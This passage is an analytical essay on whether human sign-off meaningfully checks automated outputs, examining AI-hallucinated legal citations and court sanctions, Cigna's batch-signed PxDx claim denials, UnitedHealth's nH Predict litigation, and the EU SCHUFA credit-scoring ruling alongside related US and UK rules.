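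Nobody proved that Forey used AI, but Ritchie could still order her to pay because she was responsible for the citations wherever they came from.

The judges heard a second case alongside hers, in which the client, Hamad Al-Haroun, had done the research with public AI tools. He was claiming £89.4 million under a financing agreement. His solicitor, Abid Hussain, relied on the results without checking them. Of 45 citations put before the court, 18 were to cases that did not exist, and many of the real cases did not support the point they were cited for. One fake decision was attributed to Mrs Justice Dias, the judge who received the papers. A barrister had seen the documents and advised against the application, but apparently said nothing about the citations.

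Having more people read a filing does not guarantee that any of them will check its citations. Legal Futures' *CPS admits putting hallucinated cases before High Court* describes how the Crown Prosecution Service, which prosecutes most criminal cases in England and Wales, cited two non-existent authorities. Junior counsel repeated them in a second document, and the court did not notice them when considering whether to let the case proceed. Junior counsel eventually questioned them, shortly before the other side did.

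Opposing lawyers found the fake citations in *Mata* and *Ayinde*. They also found the invented and misquoted citations in a bankruptcy motion for which the prominent US firm Sullivan & Cromwell apologised in April 2026. In all three cases, the check that caught the errors came after filing and took up the other side's time.

### Looking up a case and reading it

Checking that a case exists usually takes seconds. The non-profit Free Law Project offers a free lookup, and its software for developers can compare every citation in a brief with more than 18 million in its database. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) explains that the lookup does not check whether the case supports the point. Somebody has to read the case carefully to determine that, and they also need a citator, a service that tracks whether later courts have overturned a decision.

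Suppose a brief has 30 citations and the lawyer bills $300 an hour. Looking up the citations at 30 seconds each takes 15 minutes and costs $75. Reading the decisions at 20 minutes each takes ten hours and costs $3,000. A conscientious lawyer would have read them anyway, so AI hardly adds this cost, but avoiding those ten hours is a large part of its appeal.

A lawyer can remove fake citations from a brief and still misstate the law. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) discusses a Delaware lawyer who deleted invented quotation marks from a brief but left the false legal propositions in place. If the cases in such a brief were real, a citation lookup would not detect the problem. As models improve, a larger share of their errors may be of this kind. Hicks cites tests in which even the strongest models sometimes relied on decisions that courts had set aside, or conceded points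 unnecessarily.

### What the count can show

Charlotin's database covers decisions in which a court found or implied that somebody had relied on hallucinated material, plus a few in which AI use was only alleged. It had 206 cases in July 2025 (MPR News, 2025), and Charlotin listed 1,455 by mid-May 2026. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) put the total at 2,334 in November 2026.

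The number of new cases may have peaked. Robert reports 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin attributes the apparent decline mostly to better AI models and tools. The counts for the latest quarters may still rise, since decisions can take time to reach him.

The legal data company Vaquill AI (2026) counted 1,492 entries on 12 October for the United States, where his coverage is strongest. Of these, 885 involved people representing themselves and 587 involved lawyers. The lawyer entries rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 up to that date.

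None of this reveals how often signers miss a false citation. Let N be the number of AI-assisted filings, p the share that contain a false citation before signing, d the signers' catch rate, and r the chance that a missed one ends up in a decision that Charlotin finds. The database then records about

N·p·(1 − d)·r

cases. A count of 100 could come from 10,000 filings, of which 10 per cent contained a fake, with signers catching 80 per cent and half of the rest reaching the database. It could equally come from a million filings, of which 1 per cent contained a fake, with signers catching 98 per cent. The signature works far better in the second world, but the count is the same. A rise may also mean that opponents have become more suspicious, which would increase r.

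In July 2025 Charlotin suspected that there were "many, many, many more" cases than he had found, but he now says there are not "that many cases, all things considered". Both could be true. Lawyer Ex Machina's *How Do You Solve a Problem Like Hallucinations?* (2026) describes a proposal to make US courts report every AI-related sanction centrally. That would improve the count, but N would remain unknown.

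### What courts impose

Many courts only issue a warning. Vaquill AI found a dollar amount above $1 in 158 of the 587 US lawyer entries and a professional sanction in 116. The median amount was $3,000 and the largest was $110,204. The median equals the cost of the ten hours of reading in the example above, but a lawyer risks paying it only if somebody notices the error.

The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, imposed a heavier penalty in June 2026, suspending two lawyers from practising before it for six months and fining them $2,500 each. The court said it might have been more lenient if they had disclosed their AI use and apologised when they first corrected the filing. UIC Law Library's *Oozing Into the Courts* reports that the Seventh Circuit majority in a bankruptcy appeal only reminded a lawyer to take care, although the dissent described "an astonishing number" of erroneous and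 hallucinated citations.

Signing a filing does not always determine who is fined for its errors. In Delaware, a magistrate judge found three lawyers at fault for AI-generated authorities but fined only two of them, $3,000 each. According to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*, the third, who was local counsel, had received the brief at the last minute and took responsibility anyway. Sparing him or her rewards candour, but a signature rule is supposed to deter local counsel from accepting a brief too late to read it.

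Some penalties affect clients, who probably didn't know what their lawyer was doing. A New York judge ended a case over a lawyer's false citations and, as Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* reports, ordered him to pay nearly $39,000 to the opposing lawyers who had uncovered them, as compensation for their checking. A client who loses a case this way would have to pursue their own lawyer for compensation.

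### When the judge's order is wrong

Two US federal judges withdrew orders in 2025 after the parties pointed out errors. In New Jersey, defence lawyers told Judge Julien Neals that his opinion in a securities case attributed to their clients statements they had never made, quoted passages that the cited decisions did not contain, and misstated the outcomes of some cases. In Mississippi, Judge Henry Wingate temporarily blocked a state law against diversity programmes in public schools, then replaced the order three days later.

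Both judges explained themselves that October, after questions from Senator Charles Grassley. Neals (2025) wrote that a law school intern had used ChatGPT "without authorization, without disclosure" and against the policies of both his chambers and the law school. His policy had been verbal, and he has since put it in writing. Wingate (2025) wrote that a law clerk had used the AI tool Perplexity to help draft the order, and blamed "a lapse in human oversight". Each judge said his court had posted an early draft before the usual reviews, and that he had taken appropriate action over the staff member's conduct.

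Each judge also acknowledged responsibility for the accuracy of his orders, but neither said who had posted the draft or whether he had read it. The staff member's use of AI may explain the false quotations, but a draft with false quotations harms nobody until a court issues it. Grassley argued that judges should meet a higher standard than lawyers because their rulings bind people (Senate Judiciary Committee, *Grassley Scrutinizes Federal Judges’ Apparent AI Use in Drafting Error-Ridden Rulings*).

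Wingate's remedy was more specific. A second clerk now independently reviews every draft, and staff print each cited case and attach it to the final version. The judge then has the cases at hand but still has to read them.

### Who else should answer

Making the signer solely responsible lets a court act without first finding out what went wrong. In 466 of the 587 US lawyer entries, the database lists the AI tool only as "Implied" or "Unidentified". Sole responsibility also removes the excuse that somebody else was supposed to check. The Fifth Circuit considered a special certification rule for AI and declined to adopt one. Others have adopted such rules. For example, a 2026 amendment to one state's court rules, quoted in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), requires filings to include verification that the authorities "exist and are accurately cited". That wording is clearer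 than "reasonable inquiry", but a lawyer who signs filings without thinking may well sign the verification the same way.

Threatening signers also does little about the reasons they don't check. Forey was inexperienced, said she was extremely busy, and was working for an overstretched charity. In *Ayinde*, the High Court concluded that guidance alone had failed. It told heads of chambers and managing partners to take practical measures, and warned that they may be asked at future hearings whether they had. The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 also requires managing lawyers to set clear policies on AI. These duties make sense because a firm decides how much time its lawyers have for reading, which largely determines what share of errors they catch.

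Courts could use software to look up every citation when a filing arrives, and ask the filer about any it cannot find. Some queries would be false alarms because no database is complete, so Lawyer Ex Machina also proposes that filers attach copies of unpublished cases. A copy can be fake too, as *Mata* showed, but the other side can examine it. Automatic lookup would help people without lawyers most. In a British tax case, a woman cited nine fake tribunal decisions supplied by a friend, and did not know that free websites published the real ones.

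Tool makers can best prevent fake citations, since one improvement reaches every customer. UNC Law Library cites a 2025 article that found hallucination rates of 17 to 33 per cent in AI tools built for legal research. The vendor of such a tool could reasonably owe its customers compensation when the tool cites a case that is in no database. The signer would still have to answer to the court, because the vendor cannot know whether a real case helps a particular client. So far, the signer bears the consequences even when the tool comes from an established legal publisher. In *United States v. Farris* (2026), a lawyer admitted using Westlaw's CoCounsel, and the Sixth Circuit removed him from the case without pay and referred him to the bar.

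## Health insurance denials signed in batches

Many US states require a health insurer to have one of its own doctors, called a medical director, review a claim before refusing to pay for a treatment as medically unnecessary. The refusal letter then carries that doctor's signature. A lawyer who signs an unchecked brief risks a fine, but the medical director's signature mostly serves to assure the patient that a doctor considered the claim. Customers of Cigna, one of the country's largest insurers, have gone to court over whether its doctors actually considered their claims.

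### A list and a signature

Cigna uses a system called PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis", to check some claims for care that patients have already received. The patient's doctor submits one code for the procedure and another for the diagnosis, and PxDx checks whether the diagnosis is on Cigna's list of accepted diagnoses for that procedure. If it is, Cigna pays automatically. Otherwise PxDx flags the claim for refusal and passes it to a medical director. The flag is the system's output, and it takes effect when Cigna refuses to pay.

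ProPublica investigated this last step with The Capitol Forum in *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (March 2023). Former Cigna doctors said they signed denials in batches without opening the patients' files. "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," one said. According to internal records, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One medical director denied 121,000 in the first two months of that year. Cigna sent its medical directors a monthly scorecard showing how fast they had cleared these cases.

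At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 reviews take 100 hours, or two and a half weeks of one doctor's full-time work. At five minutes each, they would take 25,000 hours, or more than 70 doctors working full time for the two months. Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive whose team built the system, said that PxDx denials were "not reviewed by a doc or nurse". He thought individual review would be inefficient because Cigna would have to hire many more medical directors.

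Before PxDx, Cigna often paid cheap claims without looking at them, because processing a refusal could cost a few hundred dollars. Batch signing removed almost all of that cost. In 2014 Cigna considered adding a nerve test to the PxDx list and estimated that this would produce 17,800 more refusals a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 per refusal. If each refusal had cost $200 to process, Cigna would have lost money. With batch signing the refusals were profitable, and Cigna added the test. A strict review requirement might therefore have led Cigna to keep paying for the test, without doctors reading any more files.

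If the former employees are right, PxDx worked as a standing approval, in which the people who wrote the list decided which claims Cigna would refuse and the doctors signed without knowing anything about the patients that could have changed the result. This can be defensible when a plan never covers a test for a certain diagnosis, because reading the file will often make no difference. But the file may contain a second diagnosis that the treating doctor's office left off the bill. An insurer that openly relied on a standing approval would have to show how often its list was wrong, whereas a doctor's signature on each letter suggests that somebody has already checked the claim.

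### Cigna's reply

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that its doctors rejected claims without examining them. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing in which both sides set out their positions, Cigna says its medical directors looked at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information before approving a denial. It calls the 1.2-second figure inaccurate but gives no other figure in the filing.

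Cigna also argues that little was at stake. PxDx reviews happen after treatment, so they do not stop anyone from getting care. They cover about 50 common, low-cost services, and a doctor receives no more than 50 claims at a time, according to Becker's *Cigna hits back on ProPublica report 'riddled with factual errors'*. AIS Health's *News Briefs* quotes Cigna as saying it automatically pays the "vast majority" of claims that go through PxDx. Cigna says a doctor's office that used the wrong code can resubmit the claim with a new one and be paid automatically. Most of Cigna's contracts also prevent doctors in its network from billing patients for the denied amount.

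These points suggest that a wrong refusal causes a smaller loss, but they are not evidence that the doctors caught any wrong refusals. The share of claims that Cigna pays automatically is irrelevant, because the former doctors said all 300,000 were refusals.

Cigna (2023) also objects that PxDx is "not artificial intelligence or an algorithm", only software that matches codes, and Cigna (2025) again denied in court that it is an algorithm. Checking a claim against a list is an algorithm in the ordinary sense, though a far simpler one than a machine-learning model. The label makes little difference in judging the review, because a doctor with 1.2 seconds per claim could not check a recommendation from either kind of software.

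### The ruling on pushing the button

Customers sued Cigna in California in July 2023, in a case named after Suzanne Kisting-Leung, whose ultrasound Cigna had refused to cover. They alleged that their plans promised a medical director would decide what was medically necessary. Cigna replied that medical directors had made the decisions, because even by the customers' own account, doctors used the system.

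Judge Dale Drozd of the US District Court for the Eastern District of California rejected this argument in his *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss*, filed on March 31, 2025. He held that Cigna's reading, which would let an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button", conflicted with the plain language of the plan, even if he gave Cigna the widest discretion to interpret it. He took the same view of a California statute under which only a licensed physician or another competent licensed professional may deny care as medically unnecessary. He reasoned that if doctors spent 1.2 seconds on each request, they could not even oversee the algorithm.

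Drozd assumed, without finding, that the doctors had spent 1.2 seconds, because at this stage of a case a judge takes the factual allegations as true and asks whether they would amount to a legal wrong. He did look at evidence on one question, and decided it for Cigna. He accepted that PxDx had not reviewed the claims of three of the six customers, including Kisting-Leung. A Cigna medical officer swore that every PxDx refusal produces a separate letter to the patient and that no such letters existed for those three, and the customers offered no evidence to the contrary.

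The court also dismissed every claim for unpaid benefits, because the customers had not identified the plan terms that entitled them to payment. It let some of them continue with claims that Cigna had breached its duty to run the plans as promised, and that it had broken California's unfair competition law by violating the statute on medical decisions. Both claims concern how Cigna made its decisions, so a customer could win without proving that the refusal was wrong. However, a win might bring only an order to change the process, which may matter less to a patient with a $350 bill than getting the money.

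By August 2026, two named customers remained in the case and Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, according to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). The parties proposed October 29, 2026 as the date for the customers to seek permission to represent everyone affected. The court had scheduled the trial for November 30, 2027, more than four years after ProPublica's report. A similar case in Connecticut, *Snyder v. Cigna*, shares witnesses with this one.

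### nH Predict and the freedom to disagree

UnitedHealth faces a similar lawsuit over nH Predict, a program that forecasts how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital. Its subsidiary naviHealth uses the program for stays in skilled nursing facilities. The patients belong to Medicare Advantage plans, in which private insurers provide Medicare benefits. Medicare is public insurance mainly for people over 65. The plaintiffs, including the estate of the patient Gene Lokken, allege that UnitedHealth used the program in place of doctors to end coverage. UnitedHealth denies that nH Predict makes coverage decisions.

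A nursing home stay lasts days or weeks, so staff can follow the patient's progress and have much more information than two billing codes. The dispute is over whether they could act on it. STAT, a health news outlet, reported in November 2023 that naviHealth had set its staff a target of keeping stays within 1 per cent of the forecast. For a 20-day forecast, that is less than five hours. If the target applied to the average across many patients, an employee could give one person an extra week but would have to shorten other stays to compensate. An employee under such a target might read every file carefully and still follow the forecast almost every time, so measuring the time spent on each review, which looks damning in Cigna's case, would not reveal the problem.

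In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed several of the plaintiffs' state-law claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. He allowed the claims for breach of contract and breach of the implied duty of good faith to proceed. UnitedHealth's coverage documents stated that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make claim decisions, and the remaining question is whether they did. Like the Cigna case, this one now depends heavily on what the insurer told its members. An insurer that promised less would be harder to sue on this ground, so patients also need rules that apply whatever the insurer promises.

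On March 9, 2026, a magistrate judge ordered UnitedHealth to produce documents on how nH Predict works, what the company hoped to gain from it, and whether it was meant to supplant doctors' decisions (US District Court for the District of Minnesota, *Order*, 2026). UnitedHealth must also produce records of its internal AI Review Board's oversight of the program. The order also covers documents going back to November 2017 on performance evaluations, pay and discipline for staff who make recommendations about post-hospital care, including medical directors. UnitedHealth began using nH Predict in July 2019, so the plaintiffs can compare how it treated these staff before and after.

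The magistrate judge did not order UnitedHealth to hand over the source code. That seems reasonable for this dispute. The code could explain why the program forecast 20 days for a patient, but personnel records are more likely to show what happened to an employee who allowed 25 days instead.

The order also cites a 2024 Senate report which found that UnitedHealth's rate of refusing care after a hospital stay more than doubled once it began using naviHealth and nH Predict. This fits the plaintiffs' account, but a higher rate could have several causes and does not by itself show that the extra refusals were wrong. When the magistrate judge issued the order, the court had not yet decided whether staff had to follow the forecast.

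### What appeals can correct

Nick van Terheyden, a physician in Maryland, had a blood test in 2021 because his doctor suspected a vitamin D deficiency. The test confirmed it, but Cigna refused to pay the $350 bill. When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier deficiency, though he could hardly have documented one without a test. He then took the case to an outside reviewer. Seven months after the test, the reviewer found it medically necessary, and Cigna eventually paid.

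Cigna estimated in an internal document that only 5 per cent of people would appeal a PxDx refusal. Ron Howrigon, a former Cigna executive who now helps doctors in disputes with insurers, described the temptation this creates: "Why not just deny them all and see which ones come back on appeal?" A patient may reasonably decide that appealing over a bill of a few hundred dollars is not worth the trouble.

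Critics of Cigna often cite two other figures, an appeal rate of about 0.2 per cent and a reversal rate of about 80 per cent. Neither was measured on PxDx refusals. The first, cited in the complaint in *Veinbergs v. Cigna Corporation et al*, comes from a study of plans sold on the Affordable Care Act marketplaces, where people buy their own insurance. The second comes from Cathy McMorris Rodgers, who chaired a House committee. She wrote to Cigna in May 2023 that its Medicare Advantage members appealed 20 per cent of refusals and that about 80 per cent of those refusals were overturned, according to Becker's *Insurance commissioners eye Cigna following report of physicians denying claims*. ProPublica later reported that her committee had also asked Cigna how often patients appealed PxDx refusals and won.

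Even the right figures would not show how many refusals were wrong. Suppose Cigna's 5 per cent estimate is correct and 80 per cent of appeals succeed. Then 300,000 refusals lead to 15,000 appeals and 12,000 reversals. The table shows two very different situations that would produce these numbers.

| | If 20% of refusals are wrong | If 80% of refusals are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong refusals | 60,000 | 240,000 |
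| Wrong refusals appealed and reversed | 12,000 | 12,000 |
| Correct refusals appealed and upheld | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| Wrong refusals never appealed | 48,000 | 228,000 |
| Catch rate of appeals | 20% | 5% |

In the first situation, one in five patients whom Cigna wrongly refused appeals, compared with one in 80 of those it correctly refused. In the second, one in 20 of each group appeals. The first would make sense if patients could tell when Cigna was wrong, and the second if appealing depended mostly on free time and the size of the bill. The real rates could lie between these or outside them.

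The table is based on the assumption that appeals always reach the right answer, but van Terheyden's first appeal suggests that they do not. A reversal also does not always mean that the first reviewer made a mistake, because the patient's doctor may have added a record or corrected a code.

Independent doctors could better estimate the error rate by rechecking a random sample of refusals, including those that nobody appealed. If their judgments were reliable, a sample of 1,000 would give the rate to within about three percentage points. At five minutes per file, the review would take about 83 hours.

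Appeals also do less for patients in cases like UnitedHealth's. With PxDx, the patient has already had the test, so a successful appeal settles who pays for it. A patient whose nursing home coverage is ending must decide whether to leave or risk paying for the stay. If she leaves and later wins her appeal, she has still missed weeks of care.

### New rules for refusals

California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, prohibits artificial intelligence, algorithms and other software tools from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity. A licensed clinician must make the decision and consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's clinical history and individual circumstances. A doctor who signs 50 denials after seeing only the codes would struggle to meet that standard.

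Since 2024, federal rules have required Medicare Advantage plans to base decisions about medical necessity on the individual patient's condition and history. A physician or other suitable professional must review a refusal before the plan issues it. In February 2024, the agency that runs Medicare issued guidance that plans may use forecasts like those nH Predict makes to help them decide, but cannot end coverage on a forecast alone and must look at the patient's actual condition.

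Texas and Arizona also passed laws in 2025. Texas barred the companies and staff who review claims from using an automated system to make a refusal decision, even in part. Arizona's law, which took effect in July 2026, requires a medical director to review each refusal individually, use independent medical judgement and not rely solely on anyone else's recommendation. The law therefore rules out signing refusals in batches, and its requirement of independent judgement would be hard to reconcile with a target tied to a forecast.

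Federal law generally shields self-funded health plans from state insurance rules, however, and these plans cover most people who have insurance through an employer. In a self-funded plan, the employer pays workers' medical claims itself and hires a company such as Cigna only to administer the plan. In *Kisting-Leung*, Drozd held that federal law did not displace California's older statute on medical decisions, because the statute regulates insurance. He reasoned that Californians could no longer accept a lower premium in return for letting someone or something other than a licensed professional make the decisions. This is a cost of the rule, since customers who never have a claim refused help pay for the reviews.

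None of these laws sets a minimum time for a review or makes insurers measure how many wrong denials their doctors catch. A doctor who opened each file for ten seconds might satisfy an inspector who checked only the access log.

### Why approvals need no doctor

These laws generally let software approve a claim by itself but require a clinician for refusals. The main reason is that wrong approvals cost the insurer money, so it already has an incentive to catch them. Wrong refusals, like the bank's, mostly harm other people, so the insurer has less incentive to catch those.

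An approval also usually means that the insurer agrees to pay for a test the patient's own doctor ordered after examining her. A refusal overrides that doctor, often based on the judgment of someone who has never met the patient. If every approval needed a second doctor's review, patients would wait longer for care that nobody disputes.

Wrong approvals can also do harm. Unnecessary treatment can injure patients, and everyone who pays premiums shares the cost. Muney said that PxDx was partly intended to stop payment for harmful care, but refusing to pay after a treatment can only discourage future treatments. The case for human review of approvals is much stronger when the approval itself allows a treatment to go ahead, which is why Utah had doctors review AI prescription renewals at the start of its trial. Under European data protection law, the test is instead how seriously a solely automated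 decision affects the person.

It can also be hard to tell an approval from a refusal. A plan that approves 20 days in a nursing home has in effect refused the twenty-first. If the law counted this only as an approval, an insurer could let software set the length of every stay. California's ban on software delaying or modifying care helps to close that loophole.

If software handles all the approvals, doctors see only the claims it flags for denial. They may come to assume that denial is correct, much as developers who approve one harmless command after another seem to stop reading them. An insurer could counter this by mixing in claims it knows it should pay, and would also learn how often its doctors catch them.

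Medicare began testing a similar division of work in January 2026. In six states, technology companies use AI to help screen requests for selected treatments under traditional Medicare, but only a clinician may refuse one. The companies earn a share of what Medicare saves when it does not pay for treatment. Like Cigna's medical directors, their clinicians work for businesses that profit from refusals. A random recheck by independent doctors would be just as useful there.

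## Credit scores that a bank follows almost every time

Cigna both wrote the PxDx list and employed the doctors who signed its refusals. In consumer lending, one company often computes the score and another refuses the loan, so each can refer a rejected applicant to the other.

A lender refused a loan to a German woman, known in court papers as OQ, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a private credit agency. She asked SCHUFA to disclose the data it held on her and to erase entries she believed were wrong. SCHUFA told her that her score was 85.96 per cent, according to the legal scholar Nathan Genicot's *To Score Is to Decide* (Verfassungsblog, 2023). The agency described its method in broad terms but kept the factors and their weights secret. It also said that its customers made the actual decisions about contracts.

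OQ complained to the data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse, who sided with SCHUFA. She appealed to a court in Wiesbaden, which asked the Court of Justice of the European Union whether the score was itself an automated decision. On 7 December 2023, more than five years after her complaint, the Court of Justice ruled that it was, provided the lender "draws strongly" on it.

A credit score is a forecast based on how people with similar characteristics have behaved. If OQ's score meant an 85.96 per cent chance of repaying, about 86 of every 100 people with that score would repay. A bank that earned €500 on each good loan and lost €6,000 on each bad one would still lose €41,000 by lending to all 100, so it has a reason to refuse everybody in the group. A loan officer can't tell which 14 will default, but might notice that the agency has listed a debt twice or that the applicant has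 just started a better-paid job.

### What Article 22 forbids

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to "a decision based solely on automated processing". The right covers decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. The court reads it as a prohibition, so a company can break the rule even if nobody objects.

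A company may automate such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or the person has explicitly consented. In each case, the person must at least be able to give their view, contest the decision and have a human step in. Article 22 sets these minimum rights only for contracts and consent, but the court held that an authorising law must include them too. Stricter conditions apply to sensitive data, such as health records.

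Unlike the American rules on insurance claims, Article 22 does not distinguish approvals from refusals, though people who get their loan rarely complain.

Article 22 applies only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing. In *Introductory Note to Case C-634/21*, Noguera explains that companies had generally believed a human at the last step was enough to keep them outside it. Europe's data protection authorities had already said in 2017 guidelines that an employee who routinely applies an automated result without influencing it does not count as human involvement. The person must have the authority and competence to change the decision.

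### How the score became a decision

The court applied three conditions, all of which have to be met:

- **There must be a decision.** The GDPR does not define the word, but its preamble says that a decision may include a "measure" and gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. The court considered this broad enough to cover the calculation of a score.
- **It must be based solely on automated processing.** SCHUFA's software computed the score, and nobody disputed that this was profiling, meaning the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics.
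- **It must have legal or similarly significant effects.** The Wiesbaden court had found that a low score led the bank to refuse a loan "in almost all cases" (paragraph 48). The score therefore played "a determining role".

According to Noguera, a bank employee made the final decision. The court treated the score itself as the decision, so it did not have to judge how much that employee contributed. The only thing that mattered about the human review was how often the bank followed the score.

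The court also argued that a narrower reading would leave a gap in protection. People subject to an automated decision are entitled to "meaningful information about the logic involved". If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not owe OQ this information, and the bank might owe it but generally wouldn't have it. The two companies could then avoid the rule by dividing the work between them.

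The gap argument is persuasive, but the finding about "almost all cases" is less secure. In this kind of proceeding, the Court of Justice interprets EU law and takes the facts from the national court. The Wiesbaden court assumed in its question that the lender relied strongly on the score, so the judgment does not establish how German banks in general use SCHUFA's scores. Boardman and Lölfing, in *Key takeaways from the CJEU's recent automated decision-making rulings*, call that assumption questionable. In their experience as data protection lawyers, agencies typically tell lenders in their contracts not to rely on the score alone.

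### What the agency owes

Before the ruling, SCHUFA could treat compliance with Article 22 as the bank's responsibility. Now, when a lender relies strongly on its scores, SCHUFA needs one of the three exceptions. The Wiesbaden court thought only a German statute on scoring could provide one, but doubted that it did, because the statute regulates the use of scores and not their creation. The Court of Justice left that question to the Wiesbaden court. If the statute does not provide an exception, SCHUFA has been scoring people without a legal basis. Boardman and Lölfing suggest an agency could instead argue that the score is necessary for the contract between the applicant and the lender.

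SCHUFA must also explain the logic of the score and, if the applicant asks, have a person reconsider it. The bank has the same duties for its own decision if that is also solely automated.

Human intervention at the agency solves only part of an applicant's problem. An agency employee can remove a debt that the applicant paid off years ago, but can't grant the loan and probably knows nothing about her new job. The loan officer can consider the job but can't see why the score is low. Even if the agency corrects its records, the applicant still has to go back to the bank, and by then she may have lost the car or flat she wanted to buy.

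### Two banks with the same scores

Suppose two banks buy scores from the same agency, and each has 1,000 applicants with low scores. Bank A refuses 980 of them, and Bank B refuses 600.

Bank A's practice closely matches the facts the court assumed. The agency makes an automated decision when it scores somebody for Bank A, even though a loan officer signs the refusal. The court did not settle whether Bank A's refusal is a second automated decision. That depends on what the officer does.

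The ruling settles very little for Bank B. The court set no percentage, so a bank that refuses 60 per cent of low scorers might or might not be drawing "strongly" on the score. Boardman and Lölfing infer that a score falls outside Article 22 if lenders give significant weight to other factors. On that reading, the agency would owe Bank B's applicants no explanation under these rules, although one would be just as useful to the 600 people the bank refused.

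The refusal rates may also mislead readers about which bank relies more on the score. Suppose each bank's officers had judged the same files with the score hidden.

| | Bank A | Bank B |
|---|---|---|
| Low-scoring applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Refused when officers see the score | 980 | 600 |
| Refused when the score is hidden | 900 | 100 |
| Refusals added by the score | 80 | 500 |

Here the score makes far more difference at Bank B. Most of Bank A's low scorers might have had no steady income, so its officers would have refused them anyway. The Wiesbaden court found that a low score leads to refusal. That is a causal claim, but a refusal rate only shows how often low scores and refusals occur together. The approval rates for Claude Code's permission prompts had the same weakness. A regulator could learn more by having officers judge a random sample of files without the score.

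This test measures influence, and influence can be justified. The score may reflect debts to other lenders that are missing from the bank's own file. What matters for control is how many wrong scores the officers correct. Let a be the share of low scorers to whom the bank lends anyway, and q the share of low scores that are wrong. Even if every one of those loans corrects a mistake, the catch rate d cannot exceed

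a / q

If 100 of the 1,000 low scores at each bank are wrong, Bank A can have corrected at most 20 of them, a catch rate of 0.2, because it lends to only 20 low scorers. Bank B lends to 400, so it could have corrected all 100. But if only 10 scores are wrong, Bank A could also have corrected them all. So a bank that refuses 98 per cent of low scorers may still be reviewing them carefully if the scores are very accurate.

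### What the agency can know

An agency may sell the same score to two banks, a landlord and an employer. Genicot points out that the score could count as a decision when one customer uses it but not when another does. The GDPR requires the agency to inform people before it processes their data, and at that point it may not know which customers will rely on the score. This is a serious objection, because a company should be able to find out whether it is complying with the law.

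A credit agency can partly find out how lenders use its scores by asking them. A contract that tells lenders to consider other factors is only weak evidence that they do. The agency could also require each lender to report what share of applicants it refuses in each band of scores, which would take the lender little work. This would not show how much the score influenced each decision, and it would come too late for a new lender's first applicants, but it would identify the lenders that almost never depart from the score.

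Genicot suggests treating every credit agency score as a decision, whatever the customer does with it. He cites the US Fair Credit Reporting Act as a possible model. The Act requires agencies to disclose a person's score for a reasonable fee and describe the main factors that lowered it, regardless of how anyone later uses it.

However, the American rule only requires disclosure, whereas Article 22 also prohibits decisions that fit no exception. Applying all of Article 22 to every score would force agencies to find a legal exception even for scores that hardly affect anyone. It would make more sense to extend only the duty to explain. The court's argument about the gap supports giving an explanation to everyone with a score, and the agency could do this without knowing what each lender does.

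The same reasoning could apply outside banking, and Noguera expects it to reach health, insurance, housing and employment. Boardman and Lölfing think its effect on AI providers in general has been overstated, since it covers only outputs that customers weigh heavily. It could plausibly cover a forecast of how long a patient will stay in a nursing home if staff had to keep the stay within 1 per cent of the forecast.

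### What an explanation has to contain

SCHUFA had given OQ a score and an outline of its method. In 2025 the Court of Justice explained what further information a person can demand, in a case about the Austrian branch of the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet (C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because the customer's finances were inadequate according to Dun & Bradstreet's automated assessment.

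The court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. The explanation had to be concise and easy to understand, so a complex formula would not be enough. The agency might meet this requirement by explaining how different data would have changed the result.

For example, an agency might tell an applicant that she would have passed with one unpaid bill on her record instead of two. If she has only ever had one unpaid bill, she knows what to dispute, which she could not have learned from a score of 85.96 per cent.

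The court also limited when an agency can cite trade secrets to withhold information. An agency that claims secrecy must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the two sides' interests. SCHUFA's answer to OQ would probably not be enough today.

Good explanations could lead more wrongly refused applicants to appeal. If three in ten appealed, instead of the one in ten in the earlier loan example, the appeals desk's catch rate would rise from 0.1 to 0.3.

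### The British test

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since rewritten Article 22. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling. Ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful.

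The Act is more permissive than Article 22 because it lets a company fully automate a significant decision using most personal data without meeting one of the EU's three exceptions. The company must tell the person about the decision and let them respond, obtain human intervention and contest it. Tighter limits remain for sensitive data.

Guidance on AI from the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK regulator, describes meaningful involvement in more detail, although it predates the Act. Reviewers should weigh the system's recommendation, consider other relevant factors and have the authority to override the recommendation. If they routinely agree with the system and can't show that they genuinely assessed its outputs, their decisions may count as solely automated.

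On this approach, Bank A's 98 per cent refusal rate is a warning sign, but the bank could respond with records of what its officers examined. If they spent 20 minutes on each file and still followed the score 98 per cent of the time, Bank A would have a good case that its decisions involved meaningful human review. In the EU, the agency's score could still be an automated decision, because the test in *SCHUFA* is how much the lender relies on the score. British courts may take *SCHUFA* into account but do not have to follow it.

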